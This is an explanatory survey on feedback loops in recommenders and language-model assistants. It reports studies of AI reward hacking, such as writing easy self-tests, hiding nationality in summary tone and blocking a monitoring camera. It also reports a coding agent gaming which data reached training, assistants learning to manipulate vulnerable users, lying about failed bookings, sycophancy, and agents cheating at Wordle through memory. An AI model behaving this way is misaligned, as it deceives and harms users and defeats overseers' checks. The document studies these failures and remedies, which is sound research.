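U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The recommender gets credit for everything that a does, except that her taste develops as it would have after ā. (The full definition also specifies what the recommender will do at later steps.)

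With the ordinary feed as the default, the user clicks 0.5 times per visit in every row. The ordinary feed scores 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10, the guides 4 + 14 × 0.5 = 11 and the gossip 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9. The recommender picks the guides, which it would not have picked if trained myopically or on total clicks.

To use this score, the platform needs a value for Z(ā). It could simulate how her taste would develop under a policy it trusts, assume a simple rule for how tastes drift on their own, or freeze her taste at its current value. An experiment can't measure the score directly, because the user would have to see the guides and visit more often, yet have the taste of someone who had seen the ordinary feed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments cannot identify these quantities without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. The remedy therefore includes a structural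 model, in this case a causal model of the platform's users.

Errors in the model then carry over to the remedy. If the platform wrongly estimates the default click rate at 0.2, the ordinary feed scores 7 and the guides 6.8, so it gives up a useful service for no benefit. A mistake about the route is worse. Suppose gossip doesn't change her click rate but makes her open the app 18 times out of compulsion. The model treats visits as a permitted route, so gossip scores 4 + 18 × 0.5 = 13 and the platform chooses it again.

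Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it valued clicks as if readers' interests had developed naturally. Readers' interests then drifted more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Readers' loyalty, which the system was still allowed to influence, changed at the same rate as before. Training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, by contrast, slowed the drift at first but increased it later. The result suggests that a company could also fix its outer selection loop by using a path-specific score to choose between versions.

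The simulated readers' interests still drifted, though, and they drifted somewhat even when the service picked articles at random, because the readers came to like whatever they saw. The method makes users safe only if influence that nobody aimed for is mostly harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this property stability. They say that an example can disprove it but that proving it seems hard. They imagine a user for whom the most interesting content, given her current views, would also radicalize her.

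### Having no reason to change people, or a reason to keep them the same

A recommender with no incentive to change users differs from one with an incentive to keep them unchanged. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the first with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent, which is scored as if the person had stayed put, takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person falls in by accident. By contrast, an agent rewarded for keeping the person in place would have a reason to stop them from walking away.

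Suppose a user becomes interested in gossip because her friends talk about it. A path-specific recommender will start to recommend gossip to her, whereas one penalized for departures from safe shifts has some incentive to resist her new interest.

But the path-specific recommender adapts just as readily to changes it caused by accident. When the ice-cream agent was made to act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then chose the short path. In the two-item example, B's only later benefit comes through the user's changed taste, so the path-specific recommender behaves like the myopic one and ends up serving a taste it created by accident.

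### Approval in advance

A platform without a reliable user model could ask someone to judge each recommendation before seeing its results. This is the idea behind myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed at Google DeepMind. The system maximizes

immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

and gets no credit for anything that happens after the current step. In the feed example, an overseer might add 3 points for the guides and subtract 2 for the gossip. The scores are then 5, 7 and 2, and the recommender picks the guides. The 9 clicks that gossip would bring tomorrow never enter the calculation.

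Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which it had to get past its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones.
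- A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that an applicant's finances gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.
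- In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

In the two language-model tests, both methods used the same rewards for each step. They differed only in whether a reward at the second step counted towards the model's action at the first.

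MONA's drawback is that the system can learn only long-term plans that look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder until it helped win the game. A system trained with MONA would probably never have found it. They proved that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each resulting position, the system will do at least as well as the expert. But ordinary training will usually earn more reward. They therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and fix.

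The overseer must also judge the action itself, not its results. In a variation of the loan test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the final decision. The copy responded to the tone of the summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned. A platform would make the same mistake if it trained its overseer on later engagement.

A user model can cause this problem too. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the overseer simulates what the system would do next and rewards the simulated result, a perfect simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. A better user model then makes the overseer's approval less safe, unless the overseer uses the model to judge what is good for users instead of counting their clicks.

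MONA also leaves an incentive to impress the overseer within a single step. For example, a recommender might gain approval by choosing gossip with respectable headlines.

An overseer that learns its judgments from data may be too weak to teach the system much. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried such overseers in the camera test. In the original researchers' data, a neural network cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. With perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best learned overseer also prevented cheating, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that seldom finishes the task has few chances to cheat, so longer training might have produced either more skill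 or more cheating.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some systems only make forecasts and leave the decisions to people. Developers can train them with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast f and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the event's true probability is p, the average penalty is

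(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who can't affect p can reduce only the first part, and does so by being honest. A forecaster who can affect p can also reduce the second part by making the event more predictable.

Suppose a music site's forecast f that a song will be a hit raises the probability p that it becomes one, so that p = 0.6 + 0.25f.

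| Forecast | Resulting probability | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 95% | about 84% | 0.013 | 0.136 | 0.149 |

A forecast of 80% would prove accurate, but a forecast of 95% gets the best possible score even though it overstates the song's chances by 11 points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if the relation between forecast and outcome varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

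They also found that if there are only two outcomes and the principal (the person who pays for the forecast) knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome, some scoring rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as she likes. But the reward for accuracy must vary enormously. An expert might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest.

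Another solution is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast, then observe the new probabilities and repeat. This is ordinary retraining, and the stable points it reaches are honest forecasts. But which point it reaches can depend on the starting forecast, and the method does not favor points with better outcomes. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run matches the resulting probability of a run at 10%, 60% or 90%. By their formula, repeated retraining settles at 10% if it starts at 55%, and at 90% if it starts at 65%.

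Developers can also train a model on events that its forecasts could not have affected. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) cites a method that gives a language model only the evidence available before a certain date and scores its forecasts against what happened later. This training does not reward influence if the model's forecasts had no part in those events. But Hudson warns that a system trained on history could still start to influence outcomes once people act on its forecasts.

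### Forecasts for each possible decision

When forecasts affect the world through somebody's decision, the forecaster can make a separate forecast for each possible decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If officials impose social distancing whenever they expect many cases, and distancing prevents those cases, no single forecast can be right. The pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do. This approach works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

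However, a forecaster may then try to steer the decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads her to the better action and receives an average penalty of 0.25, because that action's result is hard to predict. If the forecaster claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, she picks the other action, and the penalty falls to 0.19. She doesn't discover the lie because she never tries the better action.

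*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules for yes-or-no questions whose outcomes the forecast can influence. In a model with audits, these rules remove the incentive to manipulate. Boeken and colleagues suggest penalizing the forecaster only by (p − f)², which the principal can estimate if she sees at least two results for each action taken. The forecaster then gains nothing when the principal takes an action whose result is easier to predict, but also loses nothing by lying about an action she never takes. The same researchers also describe a rule that rewards the forecaster according to how much the principal benefits. A platform could use this rule only if it knew what benefits its users.

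Hudson's remedy uses two or more forecasters and subtracts the average of the rivals' scores from each forecaster's score. Steering the principal towards an action that is easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains. He proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can ensure that she picks her preferred action and gets an honest forecast for it. In a small simulation with eight actions, an ordinarily trained model became less accurate about the actions overall as it learned to steer the choice. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the principal's benefit both kept improving. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real ones would not.

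A platform could use these methods to get honest forecasts of how users would respond to each ranking rule. But like any accurate user model, these forecasts could also help the platform find the rule that changes users in the most profitable way.

### Limits on change and outside checks

A platform can also limit how far a new ranking rule may move from the old one. A common method subtracts a charge from the reward:

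reward − β × distance between the new policy and the old

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old. Economists would recognize the advantage, since old data remain a fairly good guide after a small change. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out in *MONA*, the distance between policies does not directly measure danger. Adding one gambling advert a day may harm a user, even though it may be a smaller change than harmlessly reordering half of their cooking videos. β is also hard to choose if nobody can detect the harm when it happens. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar objection to quantilization, which asks a system to do fairly well instead of as well as possible, because somebody still has to decide how well the system should do.

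If a platform lets gossip's share of the feed grow by at most 2% a week, measured against the previous week, the share can still grow 2.8-fold in a year. Measuring from a fixed reference policy would prevent this, but would also block improvements that build up slowly.

The platform sets these limits itself and can loosen them, which is the problem of rules and discretion again. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes documents called Reward Reports that would make such design choices public and open to challenge in court. Each report would record what a system optimizes, which feedback it uses and why its designers chose these, and the designers would update it as they learned how the system behaved. Outsiders could then check whether a company that claims to use myopic training gives credit for later clicks.

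They could also test the recommender's behaviour. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, explain that an auditor must specify what to change, which outcome to observe and how to quantify it. One of their measures, reachability, is how far a user can raise the chance of seeing a particular item by changing her own ratings. Another, stability (in a different sense from above), is how well her recommendations withstand changes in other users' ratings. In their tests, matrix factorization gave users more reachability but less stability than a recurrent neural network did. High reachability would help someone who wants to escape a gossip feed, but not someone whom the feed has taught to want more gossip. To detect that change in preferences, an auditor would have to measure what users want as well as what they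 are recommended.

Gilbert and colleagues also argue that a company's use of simpler algorithms can amount to "human-driven RL", in which engineers do the work of a reinforcement-learning system. One example would be a team that releases myopic recommenders and keeps whichever one brings the most visits over a month. A Reward Report would then have to state how the team chooses between versions as well as the training reward, because the training reward alone would not reveal the incentive created by that choice.

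## What changes when the system is a language-model assistant or agent?

A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT also learns from people who have reacted to its earlier versions. But instead of choosing from a list of items, it writes each reply for one person, who has often told it what she wants and what worries her. If it works as an agent, it can also run programs, edit files or buy things. Its output can affect its own later data in several ways:

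- Users rate its replies, and the developer trains the next version on the ratings.
- It stores notes about a user and reads them in later conversations.
- It acts on something, such as a company's code or mailing list, and then observes the result.
- People publish text it wrote, and developers collect that text to train new models.

Stored notes and observed results can affect what an assistant does next without retraining, so remedies that only change training may not be enough.

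### Training on users' reactions

Developers have traditionally paid people to compare an assistant's replies according to written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained Meta's assistant partly on heart reactions from its users. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. They trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

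| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply to someone who was still talking. The prediction model was a reduced-form model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users across ten earlier versions of the assistant, but the developers had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts.

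Hearts rose in the live test, most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the test counted hearts, so it can't show whether those users were better off.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding agent Composer on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways in which the agent learned to avoid bad scores. The engineers had been discarding examples in which it sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so it learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. In both cases the agent raised its score by changing which data reached training, much as a news recommender might by driving away its least predictable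 readers.

The engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation, because users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, since a programmer will usually notice a missing edit, but someone who asks for advice may not notice flattery, or may enjoy it.

### Learning which users to manipulate

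Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what an assistant learns if some users reward it for harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, and the new version then talked to more simulated users.

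| Setting | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Travel bookings | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant first experience after the user tried it | To leave out the risks |
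| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. But every simulated user in these runs rewarded it, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic, especially for therapy. So they repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users had a background suggesting that they depended on the assistant and were easily convinced, and they rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else good advice.

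Some invented approval rates show why so small a group can matter.

| Assistant's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting adds only 1.4 points, but it doesn't reduce the reward from other users, so training does not discourage it. The assistant still targeted vulnerable users when the researchers stopped describing them as gullible.

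Most of these conversations lasted one or two turns, so the training was almost myopic. This gave no protection against manipulation, because the manipulation was rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers told them how to give feedback. The experiment therefore shows what training does with vulnerable users, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues reply that their concern holds even if only a small minority of real people give feedback of this kind.

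### Why safety training and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the assistant's harmful behaviour by mixing examples of safe behaviour into its training data. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful therapy replies fell only a little. The assistant's scores on standard tests improved, which could mislead a developer because those tests seldom contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored about the same on tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxicity as it had before.

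The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter. One gave GPT-4o-mini a written set of principles, another had it grade harm from 1 to 5, and another used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from inventing successful bookings. The assistant then learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by questioning the weather at their destination, and the judge often let this through. In the therapy task, the judge was good at spotting harmful replies, but training on the borderline conversations it accepted still produced an assistant that behaved harmfully.

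Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying to a vulnerable user, that reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

### When the assistant cannot tell users apart

Williams's assistant could find clues about each user in the conversation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when those clues are mostly missing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were in the wrong, and compared its replies with the verdict of other Reddit users.

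Before this training, the model told about 34% of the writers who were at fault that they were not. For every 10 percentage points that the researchers added to the share of validation-seeking users, this figure rose by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish writers who were at fault from those who were not, but it approved of both more readily. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong hardly helped writers who were at fault. Their rate of false reassurance rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points for those who made no request.

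In another version, the researchers told the model each user's goal during training. The model then approved of at least 96% of the writers who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Telling the model users' goals therefore spared most people the flattery and concentrated it on those who sought it. The model's approval did not match the facts more closely than before in either version.

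In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real people might reward deception less than the simulated audiences did, or notice it sooner.

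### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One real example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the training data. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and because the changes were made together, its account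 doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no pre-release test for it. It decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions. But thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward and also one of the measures in the live experiment, so an assistant that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

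The timing of the feedback mattered too. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may like a flattering reply today and trust the assistant less a month later. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour, even when live experiments look good.

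### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for those that might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for her or take over decisions that depend on her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

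The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when a user seemed to have acted against her own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then saying she regretted it. A developer who relies on ratings can therefore detect harm that users notice, but may also end up rewarding harm that they miss.

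A developer that trains on ratings usually does so through a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the full set. The preference model therefore didn't reproduce the leaning towards disempowering replies found in users' raw ratings, but it didn't correct for it either.

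The ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could seldom tell what a user did next.

### Changing what people choose

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured an assistant's influence on 2,012 real people. Each person chose an e-book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books for promotion. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

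| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

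The promoted books were chosen at random, so they were no better on average than the rest. The conversation had a large effect on people's choices, the position of the books had little effect, and the labels had no statistically significant effect.

It is less clear whether this was manipulation, meaning influence that people would not endorse. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the assistant had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books had been promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Some people evidently minded, but most who had kept their book still kept it. The experiment measured a single choice, so it does not show that anyone's taste in books changed.

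The models in this experiment followed an instruction to persuade. Like the experiment that rearranged Google's search results, this one shows how much power a company has over its users' choices, but not whether training would lead a system to use that power.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 540 scenarios to test whether 15 models, acting as assistants with a hidden sales goal, would exploit what customers told them. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant always recommended the refund. When the airline's instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave her lack of money as the reason.

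Among the nine open models tested, the share of replies that pushed the company's preferred option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. These models were also 10.4 percentage points more likely to turn a customer's situation into a sales argument if she was short of money. Twelve of the 15 models exploited either distress or money trouble. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies whatever the instructions.

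One set of instructions offered the assistant points for success and told it to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. With these instructions, the open models pushed the option in 69.3% of replies. The instructions come close to asking an assistant to build a model of the user and use it to sell, but the points may account for some or all of the increase.

Jiang and colleagues wrote the customers' messages themselves, so they measured what the models said but not what people would do. They cite an experiment with human participants by Sabour and colleagues, in which advisers based on GPT-4o, each with a hidden aim, multiplied participants' odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

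### Changing what people ask for

Users also adapt to an assistant by changing what they ask it for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how this can make a better assistant look worse. Suppose two assistants each write a usable routine email 90% of the time. The new one writes excellent routine emails more often, and it succeeds at 70% of difficult emails, compared with 30% for the old one. Users request a difficult email after getting an excellent reply, and another routine one after getting a merely usable reply. The new assistant therefore gets more difficult requests, which can pull its overall success rate below the old one's.

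| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the first request | 90% | 90% |
| Difficult requests among the second ones | 11% | 89% |
| Success with the second request | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average | 86.7% | 81.1% |

On any fixed set of emails, the new assistant does at least as well as the old one. In a live experiment it appears to do worse, because its users trust it with harder work. An assistant trained on its success rate could exploit the same effect by steering people towards easy requests, for instance by offering to do a simple task at the end of each reply.

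The opposite error is also possible. If people have learned that the old assistant can't write difficult emails, they will have stopped asking, and its logs will contain almost no requests that could show the new one is better. Li's theoretical argument applies Lucas's point to prompts, since what people ask depends on the assistant they are used to.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who, after noticing an assistant's flattery, stopped having conversations with it and used it only for practical tasks. If enough users do this, the remaining personal conversations will come mostly from people who don't mind being flattered. The next round of ratings would then make flattery look more popular than it is.

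### Feedback without retraining

An agent can respond to feedback even if nobody trains it again. Suppose a charity has an agent write a daily email to 1,000 subscribers, and gives it a record of earlier subject lines and how many people opened each email. About 20% of subscribers open emails with ordinary subject lines, but 30% open one that says "final notice". The agent reads the record and writes more subject lines like that one. Over the following months, half of the subscribers get annoyed and leave, and 32% of the rest open the emails. The open rate in the agent's record is now well above 20%, although the number of people opening each email has dropped from 200 to 160.

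Pan and colleagues studied this kind of problem in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. The context is the text a model reads before it writes, including its instructions, its earlier outputs and their results. The model's parameters stay fixed, but each result changes the context, and the model adjusts its next output to do better on whatever it has been asked to improve. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, points to loops in which one model both writes and grades a text, and the grades can keep rising while the text gets no better.

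*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested whether memory makes such behaviour persist. Agents played ten games of Wordle, in which players guess a hidden word, while keeping a memory of earlier games. They could cheat by finding the solution, and three of the five models did. They often needed several games to discover how, but once an agent had cheated, it almost always did so again. In *COBALT* (2026), researchers gave wrong test results to models that were writing code, and even recent models often changed their programs to fit those results. Both experiments involved games or code, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it leads agents to manipulate people.

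Myopic training and MONA withhold credit for later results during training, but they don't stop an agent from reading such results in its context and acting on them. Training can still teach a model to refuse deceptive methods, but the operator also has to decide which results the agent sees, how long it remembers them and who checks what it sends.

Memory of a particular user creates a similar loop. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Williams and colleagues warn that a user's feedback and stored profile could together produce harmful behaviour that appears only with that user, so a general test would never find it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalization but acknowledges that a personalized system might gradually move people's preferences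 in commercially useful directions.

Memory could also protect people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values would be less likely to distort them. Alice's assistant, from the earlier example, would need a memory to follow her instruction about unhealthy food, but it could also use that memory to identify which of her worries to soothe. A developer could find out which effect is stronger by switching memory off for randomly chosen users and comparing how often the assistant agrees with users in each group when they are wrong.

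### Generated text in later training data

Text that assistants write also ends up on the web, where developers collect data for new models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that if each model trains on the output of the one before, rare kinds of text disappear first, and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data. They called this model collapse. For example, if you fit a bell curve to 100 real measurements, draw 100 new ones from the curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat, each fit loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds only about 37% remains. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the errors stay limited if developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it, so developers can avoid collapse by keeping enough real text. If a model of user behavior did collapse, the rare cases it lost first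 could include people like Williams's vulnerable 2%. A developer who tested an assistant on users simulated by that model would then not see how the assistant affects those people.
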